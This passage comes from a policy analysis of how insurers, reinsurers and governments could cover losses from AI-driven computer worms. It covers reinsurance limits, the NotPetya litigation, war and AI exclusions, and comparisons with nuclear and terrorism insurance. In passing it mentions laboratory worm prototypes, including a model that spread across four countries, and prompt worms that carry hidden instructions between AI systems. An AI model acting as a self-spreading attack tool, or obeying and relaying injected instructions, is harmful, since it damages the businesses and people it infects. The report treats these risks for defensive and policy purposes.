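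Kunreuther and Heal's discussion of vaccination fits those worms better. A person gains more from a vaccine when few other people have had one, because the chance of infection is higher. Similarly, a firm has more reason to protect itself when its neighbours are careless. It may still spend too little on protection, because it ignores the benefit to others.

### How far reinsurance can spread a worm's losses

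Insurers already cover correlated losses. A hurricane can damage thousands of homes in a day, and reinsurers manage that risk by covering many regions. Suppose the 10,000 firms are spread evenly across ten regions, and each region has an independent 1 percent chance each year of a disaster that hits all 1,000 of its firms. The expected annual loss is still $100 million. But the chance of two or more disasters in the same year is only about 0.4 percent, so the 1-in-200-year loss is $1 billion instead of $10 billion.

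This does not work for a worm that crosses borders, because one outbreak could hit all ten regions. Covering different industries does not help much either if they run the same software. Insurers can choose customers that use different software, but this protects them better against a conventional worm than against an AI-driven one. In the earlier example of 50 weaknesses that each affect a different 1 percent of machines, suppose each of the 10,000 firms has one machine. A worm that exploits one weakness could cost the insurer at most $100 million, while one that exploits all 50 could cost it $5 billion.

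Reinsurers can still combine worms with other kinds of disaster, because a worm does not make an earthquake in Japan or a hurricane in Florida more likely. A reinsurer with $1 billion at risk from a worm and $1 billion from each of nine unrelated disasters, all with a 1 percent annual chance, is in the same position as the one with ten regions. Ten such reinsurers could together cover the full $10 billion. Covering the $100 billion that GovAI thinks a worst-case worm could cost would require 100 of them, or a much larger share from each.

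Even if enough capital exists, insurers may not be willing to use it. Ibragimov, Jaffee and Walden, in *Nondiversification traps in catastrophe insurance markets*, show that when losses have heavy tails and insurers' liability is limited, insurers may decline to offer cover or take part in reinsurance, even though sharing the risk widely would benefit everyone. *Value-at-Risk Diversification of α-stable Risks* (2017) notes that combining very heavy-tailed catastrophe risks can greatly increase a reinsurer's chance of ruin, even when the risks are independent.

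Some specialists doubt that AI creates a new kind of shared disaster. The Casualty Actuarial Society's *AI Generates Single Point of Failure Rethink* reports on a talk by analysts at the reinsurance broker Guy Carpenter. They argued that AI would make cyberattacks more frequent and severe but was not a "single point of failure", a shared technology whose breakdown would disrupt many companies. CyberCube and Cyence, two leading firms that model cyber catastrophes, agreed.

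The talk came before the worm prototypes of 2026. A worm does not need a single point of failure, since it can move between companies that share no supplier. One speaker, Matthew Berninger, came closer to this problem when he said that an attacker who goes from 10 attacks a week to 100 "could start to look like an aggregation", the industry's word for many losses from one cause.

Artzt and deVadoss go further and argue that "no single premium pool" could absorb the losses from a cheap attack on a weakness that thousands of companies share. That is true of a pool funded only by premiums. In the worked example, the highest premium raises $892 million a year from all 10,000 firms, less than a tenth of what the worm costs. A pool with enough outside capital could cover the losses, but its customers might not accept the price.

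### Estimating a risk with few past cases

Insurers also price earthquakes and other disasters that are too rare for past claims to predict losses well. They use catastrophe models, which simulate thousands of possible events and calculate the damage to insured properties. Lopez and colleagues propose similar methods for cyber risk. They combine the available data with expert judgment, generate artificial claims, and use an epidemic model to test how a contagious attack would affect an insurer's customers.

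An insurer can treat expert judgment as if it were past data. Suppose experts expect one major worm every 50 years, and the insurer gives their view the same weight as 50 years of records containing one worm. After ten years without a worm, its estimate of the yearly rate falls from 1 in 50 to 1 in 60. If one worm strikes during those ten years, the estimate rises to 2 in 60. This method gives the insurer a price and a consistent way to revise it, but for decades the price will depend mainly on the experts' initial judgment.

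The size of an outbreak is even harder to estimate than its frequency. Lopez and colleagues cite research that found WannaCry was only slightly more contagious than it had to be to spread at all. Near that threshold, a small difference in contagiousness greatly changes the size of the outbreak. In the epidemic model, if each infected machine infects 1.1 others at first and cleaned machines become immune, about 18 percent eventually catch the worm, compared with about 58 percent if each infects 1.5 others. If the same shares of firms had a loss, the insurer would pay $1.8 billion in the first case and $5.8 billion in the second.

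Hurricane losses are also easier to model than a worm's. Leung and colleagues note that hurricane damage follows a physical intensity that people can measure, whereas the failure of a widely used AI model has no obvious scale of severity. A worm has no obvious scale either. An insurer can estimate hurricane losses from wind speeds before any claims arrive, but it has no comparable measurement for a worm it has never seen.

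### Limits on what insurers owe

An insurer can limit how much it pays on each policy. In the example, a $1 million limit means the insurer cannot owe its 10,000 customers more than $10 billion in total, however destructive the worm. This largely meets the condition that insurers should be able to state the worst case.

A limit does not make losses independent, though. All 10,000 firms could claim the full $1 million in the same year, which is why the premium in the worked example is so high. Lowering every limit to $100,000 would cut the insurer's worst case to $1 billion, but each firm would bear the other $900,000 of its loss.

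Low limits may also drive customers away. The French survey cited by Lopez and colleagues found that some large companies preferred to spend on security because the available insurance did not cover enough. Losing customers shrinks an insurer's pool, which makes the remaining risks harder to spread.

Limits don't completely solve the problem of heavy tails either. Ibragimov and Walden show that pooling capped losses can still increase risk if the cap is high and the pool is small. With enough policies, pooling becomes useful again. A large insurer with modest limits is therefore in a much better position than a small one that sells very high limits to a few big companies.

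### Whether losses would be partial

A worm may never reach most of an insurer's customers. If it starts at one of the 10,000 firms and the number infected doubles every three days, it will infect about 1,000 in 30 days. If defenders stop it then, the insurer owes at most $1 billion. Some victims may also recover cheaply from backups. Guy Carpenter's analysts cited Tom Johansmeyer's argument that people can reverse much of the damage from a cyberattack, which makes the maximum losses lower than in other large disasters.

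Because the worm spreads slowly, an insurer could warn its other customers, in any country or industry, after the first few claims. But someone has to notice the worm first. If that took 33 days, the median delay that Eling and colleagues found for cyber incidents in general, the number of infected firms would have doubled 11 times, to about 2,000.

Owners would probably notice sooner if the worm destroyed files as it spread. If it waited for a set date instead, the insurer would receive all the claims at once.

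## What existing insurance policies would pay

Insurers owe only what their policies cover, which may be much less than the damage a worm does. The food distributor in the earlier liability example lost $3 million: $400,000 to restore its computers and $2.6 million in profit while it could not trade. Suppose it holds five common types of business policy.

### The distributor's policies

| Policy | Trigger | What it could pay after a worm | Where it usually stops |
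|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | A break-in or malware on the firm's computers | Investigation, data recovery, lost profit and some claims by others | At the policy limit, and at exclusions such as war |
| Property | Physical loss or damage | Ruined equipment and the profit lost as a result | Many policies now exclude cyberattacks and damage to data |
| General liability | Someone else's injury or property damage | Legal defence and compensation | Standard US wording does not treat data as tangible property |
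| Professional liability | A client's claim that the firm's work was faulty | Legal defence and compensation | The firm's own losses |
| Crime | Theft of money or securities | The stolen money | Wiped data and lost profit |

The distributor's best claim is under its cyber policy, which normally covers a break-in whether a person or a program chose the method. Suppose the policy has a $2 million limit, a $100,000 deductible, and a 12-hour wait before it covers lost profit. If the distributor is closed for 13 days and loses $3 million in total, including $200,000 a day in lost profit, the wait and the deductible each remove $100,000 from the claim, leaving $2.8 million. The insurer pays $2 million and the distributor bears the remaining $1 million of its loss.

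The distributor's other policies could apply if the worm did other kinds of harm. If it switched off the distributor's freezers and customers fell ill, general liability insurance would normally cover their claims. If it transferred money out of the distributor's bank account, the crime policy might pay. If the distributor sued the animation studio whose infected machines attacked it, the studio could claim on its own cyber policy, but such policies often have a single limit for both a firm's own losses and claims against it.

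### Merck and Mondelez

Property insurance has paid for damage from a worm before. When the NotPetya worm struck in 2017, the drug company Merck held 26 "all risks" property policies, which cover every cause of loss they do not exclude. The policies provided up to $1.75 billion in coverage above a $150 million deductible and counted corrupted data as physical damage. NotPetya infected about 10,000 of Merck's machines within 90 seconds and eventually more than 40,000. Merck claimed $1.4 billion.

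In August 2018 most of the insurers refused to pay, citing an exclusion for "hostile or warlike action" by a government, its armed forces or its agents. Their consultant, Kroll, had concluded that people working for Russia very likely carried out the attack.

Merck sued and won in the trial court in 2021. In *Merck & Co., Inc. v. Ace American Insurance Company* (2023), the Appellate Division upheld that decision against the eight insurers still contesting the claim, which had about $699 million at stake. The insurers had argued that "hostile" covered any government act that showed ill will. The court held that insurers must prove an exclusion applies, that courts must read exclusions narrowly, and that this one required military action. The exclusion therefore did not apply to an attack on a supplier of accounting software and its civilian customers, whoever was behind the attack.

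The court also looked at how judges had applied similar wording. In one case, a flare dropped from an aircraft during the Vietnam War burned down a milk plant near Saigon, and the exclusion applied because the flare was part of a military operation. No court had applied such wording to anything like NotPetya. The trial judge added that insurers knew states were carrying out cyberattacks but had not changed the wording.

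The judges therefore never decided whether Russia was responsible, and they declined to say which cyberattacks the exclusion might cover. New Jersey's Supreme Court agreed to hear an appeal, but Merck settled just before the argument, as Bloomberg Law's *Merck $1.4 Billion Cyberhack Settlement Ends ‘Warlike’ Act Claim* (2024) reported. The terms are confidential, according to Insurance Journal's *Merck Settles Coverage Dispute With Insurers Over War Exclusion in NotPetya Attack* (2024).

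The food company Mondelez had a similar dispute with its insurer, Zurich. NotPetya affected 1,700 of Mondelez's servers and 24,000 laptops and cost it more than $100 million, according to court documents described by SC Media. Mondelez's property policy expressly covered damage from "the malicious introduction of machine code or instruction". Masters (2022) recounts that Zurich first agreed to advance $10 million, refused cover in June 2018 because of a war exclusion, and withdrew the refusal in July. The case still went to court, and they settled in 2022.

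A specialist at the insurance broker Aon, quoted in The Record's *Mondelez and Zurich reach settlement in NotPetya cyberattack insurance suit*, was not surprised by the settlement. The policy was property insurance with some cover for cyber events, and Mondelez had reason to feel confident. A company can learn little from either case about a property policy it buys today, because insurers have since rewritten many such policies to exclude cyber losses.

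### Clauses for state-backed attacks

Insurers also rewrote their war exclusions. In August 2022 Lloyd's of London, a marketplace where many insurers sell cyber policies, told its members to address state-backed attacks explicitly in stand-alone cyber insurance. The rules took effect in March 2023.

Lloyd's Market Association's *War and Cyber Operation Exclusion No. 1* (2025), the strictest of the model clauses, excludes every cyber operation by a state. The most widely adopted clause, the association's *War and Cyber Operation Exclusion No. 4* (2025), excludes a state's cyber operation if it is part of a war or of immediate preparation for one. It also excludes an operation that does major harm to a country's security, defence or essential services, such as hospitals and banks, but computers outside that country remain covered.

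| Attack that infects a company's computers in the United States | Clause No. 1 | Clause No. 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Criminals act without a state's direction or control | Not excluded | Not excluded |
| A state disables another country's hospitals, outside any war | Excluded | Not excluded |
| A state disables US hospitals | Excluded | Excluded |
| A state attacks as part of a war, and the malware spreads to the US | Excluded | Excluded |

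It is unclear how clause No. 4 would have applied to NotPetya. Most of Merck's computers were outside Ukraine, so Merck could have relied on the exception for machines elsewhere. But that exception does not apply to attacks that are part of a war, and insurers could have argued that NotPetya was part of the armed conflict between Russia and Ukraine, which had been going on since 2014.

Lloyd's has since announced, in *State backed cyber attack wordings* (Turk, 2024), that from January 2025 its insurers could no longer use clauses that cover wartime cyber attacks spilling over into other countries. They can still sell that cover if they grant it clearly and separately.

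### Proving who released the worm

Both clauses apply only if a state carried out, directed or controlled the attack, and the insurer must prove this. To identify an attacker, investigators often rely on the servers used, code reused from earlier attacks, and the choice of victims. An AI-driven worm could leave much less of this evidence, because it can work without the attacker's servers and chooses its own attacks and victims. Investigators might still identify the worm's maker from its harness and the first infected machine, and intelligence agencies may have other evidence.

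A state that released a worm and then lost control of it would probably still have carried out a cyber operation under these clauses. The clauses are harder to apply to a worm that a state built and somebody else altered and released again. If the insurer cannot show which version infected the distributor, it may have to pay.

Insurers have tried to make attribution easier. Under the "A" versions of the Lloyd's clauses, both sides must consider reasonable evidence, which may include a government's official finding, while the "B" versions omit this requirement (Jenner & Block, *The State of the Insurance Market for Cyber Incidents*). Munich Re's *War and Cyber Operation Exclusion* (2023) goes further and lets the insurer rely on a reasonable inference if the affected country's government has not blamed another state.

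Governments can take a long time to decide who was responsible for an attack. The United States publicly blamed Russia for NotPetya in February 2018, almost eight months after the attack. A company whose computers no longer work cannot wait that long. Insurers may pay for the emergency response while reserving the right to refuse the rest of the claim, according to *State sponsored cyber-attacks and insurance*, by the law firm Simmons & Simmons.

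War exclusions are hard to apply even when someone claims responsibility for an attack. Handala, a group linked to Iran, said in 2026 that it had wiped more than 200,000 systems belonging to Stryker, a US maker of medical devices. *Stryker cyberattack tests insurers' war exclusion boundaries* (Araullo, 2026) reported in March that the US government had not formally attributed the attack. Large companies also buy cover in layers from several insurers, and the broker Marsh has seen five or more different war exclusions in one company's cover, so one insurer might have to pay a claim that another could refuse.

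None of these clauses would protect insurers from a worm released by a criminal or a hobbyist, however much damage it did. Turk accepts that state-backed attacks are not the only source of systemic cyber risk.

### Widespread events and failed infrastructure

Other clauses limit the insurer's losses regardless of who the attacker was. Cyber policies commonly exclude failures of electricity, telecommunications or internet infrastructure that the policyholder does not control. If a worm disabled the local power company and the distributor had to close, its cyber insurer would probably not pay, because the closure was caused by the power failure rather than by an infection of the distributor's own computers. If the worm infected those computers as well, the distributor and its insurer would have to work out which losses came from the infection.

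Some insurers pay less when an attack hits many unrelated companies. In 2021 Chubb, one of the largest cyber insurers, introduced separate limits and deductibles for widespread events. These terms often refer to a shared supplier or software flaw, so they might not clearly apply to a worm that enters each company through a different weakness, unless they also include a general category for any attack that spreads widely.

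Chubb also reduces cover for neglected software. Policyholders who haven't fixed a flaw within 45 days of its publication in a US government database bear a growing share of the loss. The distributor was attacked six weeks after a patch was released, so it might just have qualified for full cover. WannaCry and NotPetya both struck more than 45 days after the patch. A clause about unpatched software would not apply if the worm got in with a stolen password.

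Insurers usually check policyholders' security only once a year, according to Insurance Thought Leadership's *AI Systems Reshape Cyber Insurance Risk*, so a patching deadline gives policyholders a reason to act between checks. According to an opinion article in Insurance Journal, insurers will probably widen exclusions for events that look like systemic failures. Victims would then bear more of a worm's damage.

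### Exclusions for AI

Since late 2025, US insurers have also asked state regulators to let them exclude AI from ordinary business policies. Wilkins's *Insurance Companies Are Terrified to Cover AI* reports that the insurer W. R. Berkley proposed excluding claims based on "any actual or alleged use" of AI. ISO, which writes standard policy forms for US insurers, produced exclusions for generative AI that took effect on 1 January 2026. According to *The coverage gap*, from the newsletter aicentral, the two main versions are CG 40 47, which excludes both physical injury claims and claims over published content, such as defamation, and CG 40 48, which excludes only claims over published content.

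Regulators approved more than 80 percent of insurers' requests to exclude AI, according to a news report cited in *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS. An approved exclusion takes effect only when an insurer adds it to a policy. AIG, for example, asked for permission but said it had no plans to use it.

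Other insurers have added generative AI exclusions to their policies. Rosanes (2026), in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*, counted 2,369 records of these exclusions in force in August. Rosanes (2026) also reported, in *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies*, that the ISO exclusion was on thousands of general liability policies by September. Lucas (2026), in *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI*, found in November that such exclusions were also spreading through professional liability insurance.

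If the worm turned off the distributor's freezers and a customer fell ill, the general liability insurer could argue that the illness arose out of generative AI because the worm used it. The distributor, which did not use AI itself, could reply that courts read exclusions narrowly, as they did in Merck's case, and that this one was meant for companies' own use of AI. Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, expects disputes over the new exclusions. Berkley's wording would be harder to get around, because the phrase "any actual or alleged use" is not limited to use by the policyholder.

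These exclusions would not affect most of the distributor's $3 million loss, because they apply to liability policies and its main claim is under its cyber policy. CSIS notes that stand-alone cyber insurance still covers security breaches involving AI. However, some insurers cap AI-related losses under cyber policies at a small fraction of the normal limit. Such a cap would apply to the distributor's claim only if it included attacks by AI as well as failures of the policyholder's own AI.

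A cyber exclusion as broad as Berkley's would be much more serious. Attackers increasingly use AI, so the insurer could refuse a large share of ordinary claims as well as those caused by worms. John Doyle, Marsh's chief executive, warned that a broad AI exclusion could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*).

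### What insurers say they cover

In May 2026 Leung and colleagues mapped 55 AI-related threats against 26 insurance products and exclusions. Three people independently coded each of the 1,430 combinations, using insurers' public materials, regulatory filings and press reports. They found a public position for 461 combinations. Insurers expressly covered the threat in 53 percent of these and excluded it in 20 percent. The other 28 percent were "silent", meaning the policy did not clearly include or exclude the threat, so a claim would depend on how a court read older wording.

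The 53 percent is an upper limit because the coders counted a threat as covered if an insurer's marketing named it, even though conditions in the contract might defeat a claim. The Geneva Association, an insurance research group, found much less coverage in 2025 when it compared 14 AI risks with eight main types of corporate insurance. CSIS reports that coverage was available for only 13 of the 112 combinations, limited for 9 and excluded for the other 90. The results differ partly because Leung and colleagues included specialist AI policies, which few companies have. Those policies generally pay at most $25 million to $50 million per customer.

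Leung and colleagues found that standard cyber insurance and four specialist products expressly covered "AI worms". Technology firms' professional liability insurance neither expressly covered nor excluded them. Two exclusions did apply to them, Berkley's and one for architects, engineers and other design professionals. But the study describes AI worms largely as a way to spread hidden instructions between AI systems, which fits prompt worms better than AI-driven worms. Its separate category for attacks carried out with AI is closer to the Toronto prototype. Standard cyber insurance and two specialist products covered that category, and none of the exclusions applied to it.

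The study also identifies a group of risks that conventional private insurance does not handle well. It treats only one of them as a new insurance problem, the dependence of many companies on a few AI models. A fault in one model could cause losses at every company that uses it, and no product in the study covers the combined loss.

That finding matters for prompt worms because some models resisted AgentWorm much better than others. An insurer could reduce its risk by avoiding a customer base that relies on one vulnerable model. This would not help against an AI-driven worm, which can attack companies that use no AI.

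### Insurers' capacity and the size of the loss

Insurers have paid for only part of the damage from past cyber disasters. NotPetya caused up to $10 billion in damage, and Property Claim Services, which compiles insured losses, estimated that a little over $3 billion of it was insured. Most of that insured loss fell under policies that were not designed as cyber insurance, such as Merck's. Insurers have since removed much of that coverage, so they might pay a smaller share of the damage from a similar worm today.

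In July 2024, a faulty update to CrowdStrike's security software crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Parametrix, a firm that models cyber risk, estimated direct losses of $5.4 billion at the largest US companies, excluding Microsoft, and expected insurance to cover 10 to 20 percent. Many companies recovered before their waiting periods ended or had losses below their deductibles. A worm that wiped computers would cause longer outages, so more losses would exceed those thresholds, but more would also exceed policy limits.

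The table applies a range of 10 to 30 percent, based on these two cases, to two possible worms. It compares the result with worldwide cyber premiums, which were about $15 billion in 2024.

| | $10 billion worm | $100 billion worm |
|---|---|---|
| Insured loss | $1 billion to $3 billion | $10 billion to $30 billion |
| Share of a year's cyber premiums | 7 to 20 percent | 67 to 200 percent |
| Loss left with victims | $7 billion to $9 billion | $70 billion to $90 billion |

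Insurers could probably absorb the smaller event, although most premiums go to ordinary claims and expenses. The larger event could use up one or two years of premiums, and insurers would have to pay much of it from capital.

Reinsurers would share the cost, since they receive roughly half of insurers' cyber premiums. Insurers can also sell catastrophe bonds, whose investors lose some or all of their money if losses from a disaster exceed an agreed level. But cyber catastrophe bonds provided less than $1 billion of cover at the end of 2024, at most a tenth of the insured loss from a worm that caused $100 billion in damage.

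Aon estimates that reinsurers worldwide had more than $700 billion of capital at that time, enough to cover a much larger share of the damage. But most of that capital also backs other risks, such as hurricanes and earthquakes, and its owners would have to accept more exposure to cyberattacks. Even then, insurers would pay only companies that had bought cyber insurance, and many small businesses have none.

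## Whether inspection by insurers, industry pools or state guarantees could fill the gap

If a worm did $100 billion of damage, its victims would probably bear $70 billion to $90 billion of the loss themselves. Insurers, AI companies or governments could agree in advance to pay more of it. Such agreements can also reduce the damage if whoever would have to pay requires precautions first. Insurers have done this for boilers, cars and nuclear reactors, but in those cases they had contracts with the people who controlled the danger.

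### How insurers make customers more careful

An insurer can charge careful customers less, inspect their premises, or refuse to cover anyone who lacks a particular safeguard. Many cyber insurers require customers to log in with a second proof of identity besides a password. Insurers also pay for research and lobby for stricter laws. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) notes that American car insurers developed crash tests long before the government's road safety agency did, and later campaigned for compulsory airbags.

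These efforts have to make up for moral hazard. Suppose a firm has a 1 percent chance each year of losing $3 million to a worm, and spending $10,000 a year on security would halve that chance. Without insurance, the spending is worthwhile because it saves an average of $15,000 a year. If a policy would pay $2 million of the loss, the firm itself saves only $5,000 a year, so it has no financial reason to spend the money. An insurer that could see the improvement would expect to save $10,000 a year in claims. If it cut the premium by that much, the firm would again save $15,000 a year.

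A discount like this only brings the firm back to where it was without insurance. Trout, who works for a company that insures AI systems, argues that insurance reduces harm overall only if something was already making firms too careless and insurers are willing and able to correct it.

Firms may be too careless because they could not pay for the harm they cause, because they expect a government rescue, or because they underestimate rare disasters. Suppose the managers in the example think the chance of an attack is only 0.2 percent. Halving it then seems to save $3,000 a year, so without insurance they would not spend $10,000 to do it. With insurance they would, because the premium falls by $10,000 and they also expect to save $1,000 in uninsured losses. But managers who underestimate the risk may refuse to buy a policy that seems to cost five times too much. Trout therefore thinks some kinds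 of insurance have to be compulsory.

Whether insurers work to prevent losses depends on the customer, the insurer, the market and the risk. They do most for large companies, and people in the industry told Trout that policies with limits above about $100 million get far more attention than others. Mutuals, insurers owned by their policyholders, have the best record of preventing losses. Competition can discourage insurers from paying to improve a customer's safety, because the customer may then switch to a rival. The type of risk matters too. Studies of pollution insurance suggest that it reduces large spills and leaks, but some found that it made small, frequent pollution worse.

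### What insurers could do about a worm

Trout applies this test to AI developers. The first condition clearly also holds for the companies a worm might infect. Many neglect basic security, and they rarely pay for the damage their infected machines do to others. An insurer can press them to install patches, divide their networks and replace default passwords, which all help against a worm regardless of which model it uses.

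The second condition is harder to meet. Trout reports that cyber insurance typically costs between 0.05 and 0.5 percent of the policy's limit. A $2 million policy like the food distributor's would bring in $1,000 to $10,000 a year, too little to pay for both a thorough inspection and claims. Insurers instead send small customers questionnaires and scan their internet-facing machines from outside. Neither method reliably shows how far a worm could spread once inside the network, where the Toronto prototype did all its damage.

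Insurers can also cut their costs without preventing harm. If a customer faces lawsuits, its insurer may save more by limiting the evidence of carelessness than by improving security. Trout cites research by Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, which found that cyber insurers hire lawyers who keep damaging findings about an attack secret. During an outbreak, other companies might need those findings to protect themselves.

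No insurer has a contract with the person who releases the worm, whoever wrote its harness or everyone who downloads the model. Trout accepts that insurance can reduce accidents but not deliberate attacks: "Insurers will never replace the police." Kidnap insurance is a partial exception. A few insurers dominate that market, and researchers credit this concentration with helping insurers keep cover from encouraging kidnappers. But kidnappers have to negotiate to get their money, and if a worm wipes files on a set date, insurers have nobody to negotiate with.

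### Cars, boilers and buildings

Massachusetts made liability insurance compulsory for drivers in 1927, and according to CSIS every other state except New Hampshire eventually did the same. The required coverage is small, commonly $25,000 per injured person, because one crash rarely hurts many people. Crashes are also so frequent that insurers soon learn which drivers and cars are dangerous. Trout cites a US study which found that drivers who let their insurer monitor them were already safer than average, and that monitoring made them 30 percent safer.

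Car insurance works because each car has a registered owner and most losses are small. Nobody registers the copies of a downloaded model, and an insurer might see no claims from an AI-driven worm for years and then thousands in a month.

Insurers can inspect boilers and buildings. The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company has combined inspection with insurance since 1866. Insurers founded Underwriters Laboratories in 1894 to deal with the new hazards of electricity (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, 2026). Two years later, fire insurers founded the National Fire Protection Association. Most state and local governments adopt its model safety codes.

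A network that passes inspection can become vulnerable the next day, when someone publishes a new exploit, whereas a building's wiring that passes will probably still be sound a month later. Fire is still a useful comparison because, like a worm, it spreads from careless owners to careful ones. A legally binding fire code covers every building, whether or not its owner has insurance. Security rules for connected devices work similarly, and they protect against worms without requiring inspections by insurers.

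### Nuclear power

In the 1950s, US electricity companies would not build nuclear plants without affordable insurance, and insurers would not offer enough of it. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 resolved this by requiring operators to carry insurance, directing victims' claims to them and committing the government to help with the largest losses.

Trout and colleagues describe three layers of cover for nuclear accidents in the United States. Ordinary insurers pay roughly the first $500 million. The nuclear industry pays about the next $13 billion, with every operator contributing, including those that had no accident. The government is the third layer in their account, though for commercial reactors the law only commits Congress to decide what further compensation is needed. Countries that have joined the Paris Convention, a treaty on nuclear liability, also use three layers but guarantee much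 less in total. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) puts the layers at a minimum of €700 million from private insurance, €500 million from the country concerned and €300 million from the member states together.

American Nuclear Insurers, the pool that provides the first layer of cover in the United States, employs nuclear engineers to inspect plants and charges more for those they rate as riskier. The insurers also seem to have judged the danger well. A 1981 study inferred from their premiums that they expected serious core damage about once in 400 years of a reactor's operation, whereas a government study had estimated once in 20,000 years. According to Trout, accident data later showed that the insurers were closer.

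Operators also police one another, because an accident at one plant damages them all. They run a body that inspects plants and shares good practice. When one company ignored the body's warnings, the body raised them with the company's board and the government regulator, and the chief executive lost his job.

All of this depends on the small number of reactors. The United States has fewer than 100, each with a licence and an operator who can shut it down. The developer of an open-weight model cannot list the machines that run it or switch them off. An insurer would learn little about those machines by inspecting the developer's offices.

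### Ships

Shipowners have insured one another through mutual clubs since 1855, according to Afroze, a legal researcher. The clubs cover harm to others, such as injuries and oil spills. If claims exceed the money collected, the club can ask its members for more. In recent years each club has paid the first $10 million of a claim and shared the part between $10 million and $100 million with the other main clubs. Together they buy reinsurance for claims up to about $3 billion.

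A club can exclude an owner who neglects a ship, which can put the owner out of business. Nearly all major oil ports turn away tankers without this insurance, according to CSIS. In 2012 the United States and its European allies used sanctions to cut off cover for ships carrying Iranian oil, and Iran's exports fell sharply.

A club of AI developers could also expel a careless member. But people could still download and run that member's models, because models don't pass through anything like a port, where they could be stopped before they run.

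### Terrorism

Before the attacks of 11 September 2001, ordinary US business policies usually covered terrorism at no extra charge. The attacks cost insurers about $59 billion in 2024 prices, according to the *Report on the Effectiveness of the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program* (2026) by the Federal Insurance Office, the part of the US Treasury that monitors insurance. Insurers then began to exclude terrorism or raise prices steeply. Trout reports that the premium per dollar of cover at Chicago's O'Hare Airport rose more than 275-fold.

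The Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002 brought insurers back. They have to offer terrorism cover to business customers, and the government shares the cost of a large attack. Each insurer first pays losses equal to 20 percent of its eligible premiums from the previous year. The government pays 80 percent of the rest if insurers' combined losses exceed $200 million. Payments stop once total losses reach $100 billion in a year.

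If an insurer earned $1 billion in eligible premiums last year and owed $700 million after an attack, it would pay the first $200 million and a fifth of the remaining $500 million, or $300 million in total. The government would pay the other $400 million and later recover some of that from the industry.

Insurers cannot inspect a worm's makers, just as they cannot inspect terrorists, although they can examine the buildings that terrorists might attack. The terrorism insurance programme shows that private cover can survive without inspection of the attackers if the state takes most of the extreme loss. But a state guarantee may also make people less careful. Trout and colleagues call the programme a "straight subsidy" and cite evidence that it has created this moral hazard.

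### Pandemics

When governments closed businesses in 2020, many owners found that their insurance did not cover the lost income. Some policies excluded viruses, and others paid only if there was physical damage. The wording was sometimes so unclear that courts made insurers pay for losses the insurers thought they had excluded. Much of the support came from governments instead. The US Paycheck Protection Program alone lent small businesses about $800 billion and later forgave most of it.

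Life insurers did better, because they had included epidemics in their models for years. Trout concludes that insurers can price a danger they know about, even if its probability is very uncertain, but fail badly with dangers they have not considered. The laboratory prototypes should help, since they give insurers warning of AI-driven worms.

Trout also relies on weak evidence from 2017 to argue that insurers had priced cyber disasters correctly. US cyber insurers paid out only 32.4 percent of their premiums that year, despite WannaCry and NotPetya, largely because they had promised to cover little. Most of NotPetya's insured losses fell on property and other policies that were not sold as cyber insurance.

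### The comparison

| Risk | Policyholder who controls the danger | Countable sources of risk | Limit on the worst loss | Scope for inspection | Who pays for an extreme loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cars | Yes, the driver | Yes, registered vehicles | Yes, low for each crash | Some, through monitoring | Rarely needed |
| Boilers and fire | Yes, the owner | Yes | Roughly, the value of what could burn or explode | Good | Reinsurers |
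| Nuclear power | Yes, the operator | Yes, licensed reactors | On what operators owe, not on the damage | Good | All operators, then perhaps the state |
| Shipping | Yes, the shipowner | Yes | Mostly | Good | Other shipowners and reinsurers |
| Terrorism | No | No | On what the US programme pays, not on the damage | Only of possible targets | The state, for certified attacks |
| Pandemic closures | No | No | No | Very little | The state, without a prior agreement |
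| AI-driven worm | No, only the victims buy cover | No | No | Only of insured networks | Nobody has agreed to |

On these five points, a worm is closest to terrorism and pandemics, the two risks for which governments had to step in. But inspecting possible victims would do more against a worm than against a pandemic, because a company without exploitable weaknesses can keep a worm out and stay open, whereas even clean restaurants had to close in 2020.

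### Compulsory insurance for AI developers

Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, proposes a version of the nuclear system for developers of the most advanced models. The developer would be strictly liable for events that cause, or easily could have caused, catastrophic losses, and victims could not sue anyone else. The law would cap the developer's total liability. Trout doubts that a cap much above $200 billion would make developers any more careful.

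Developers would also have to buy insurance. A company that could never pay for a catastrophe has too little reason to avoid one, and the companies that move fastest are probably those that most underestimate the danger. An annual premium would make them pay something towards the risk. Because the insurer would set the price, a company's own estimate of the danger would matter less.

In the 2025 article, Trout adds that each leading developer should have to carry at least about $2 billion of cover for named catastrophes, and not through a subsidiary that insures only its parent. Based on conversations with insurers, Trout expects them to charge 6 to 10 percent of the limit for a few hundred million dollars of cover. A $300 million policy would cost $18 million to $30 million a year. Insurers would probably refuse to sell much more than $500 million, so the government would have to encourage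 developers to form a mutual insurer, or force insurers to create a joint pool.

The best argument for using this plan against worms is its timing. An insurer that might owe $2 billion would have good reason to ask for tests with a realistic harness before release, while the developer can still keep the weights private. Victims would also benefit because they would not have to prove that the developer was careless.

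But $2 billion would cover only a fifth of the losses from a worm that caused $10 billion in damage, and 2 percent if it caused $100 billion. The plan might also exclude the models that worms are most likely to carry. Qwen3.6-27B, which spread through four countries in the Palisade test, comes from a Chinese company, so a US law limited to the leading American developers would not apply to it.

Published weights also create a risk that outlasts the policy. Somebody could build a worm in 2036 from a model released in 2026, after the developer had stopped paying premiums or gone out of business. Trout notes that insurers struggle with such delays. Asbestos insurers received enormous claims decades after the exposure.

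The rule that victims can sue only the developer suits worms poorly. A nuclear operator controls the plant, so little is lost by protecting its suppliers from lawsuits. With a worm, the maker of a flawed router and the owner of an infected network may be able to act long after the developer has lost control, and protecting them from lawsuits would weaken their incentive to do so. Trout and colleagues point out that under such rules the liable company can usually still sue others to recover what it has paid, which would preserve some of that incentive.

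Lawmakers could instead make businesses insure their own networks. This insurance would pay victims no matter which AI model the worm used, and it would put pressure on people who can still patch and segment their networks. But insurers would have to check millions of small firms, each paying a low premium. One worm could also bankrupt the insurers if many of those firms claimed at once.

### Mutual pools

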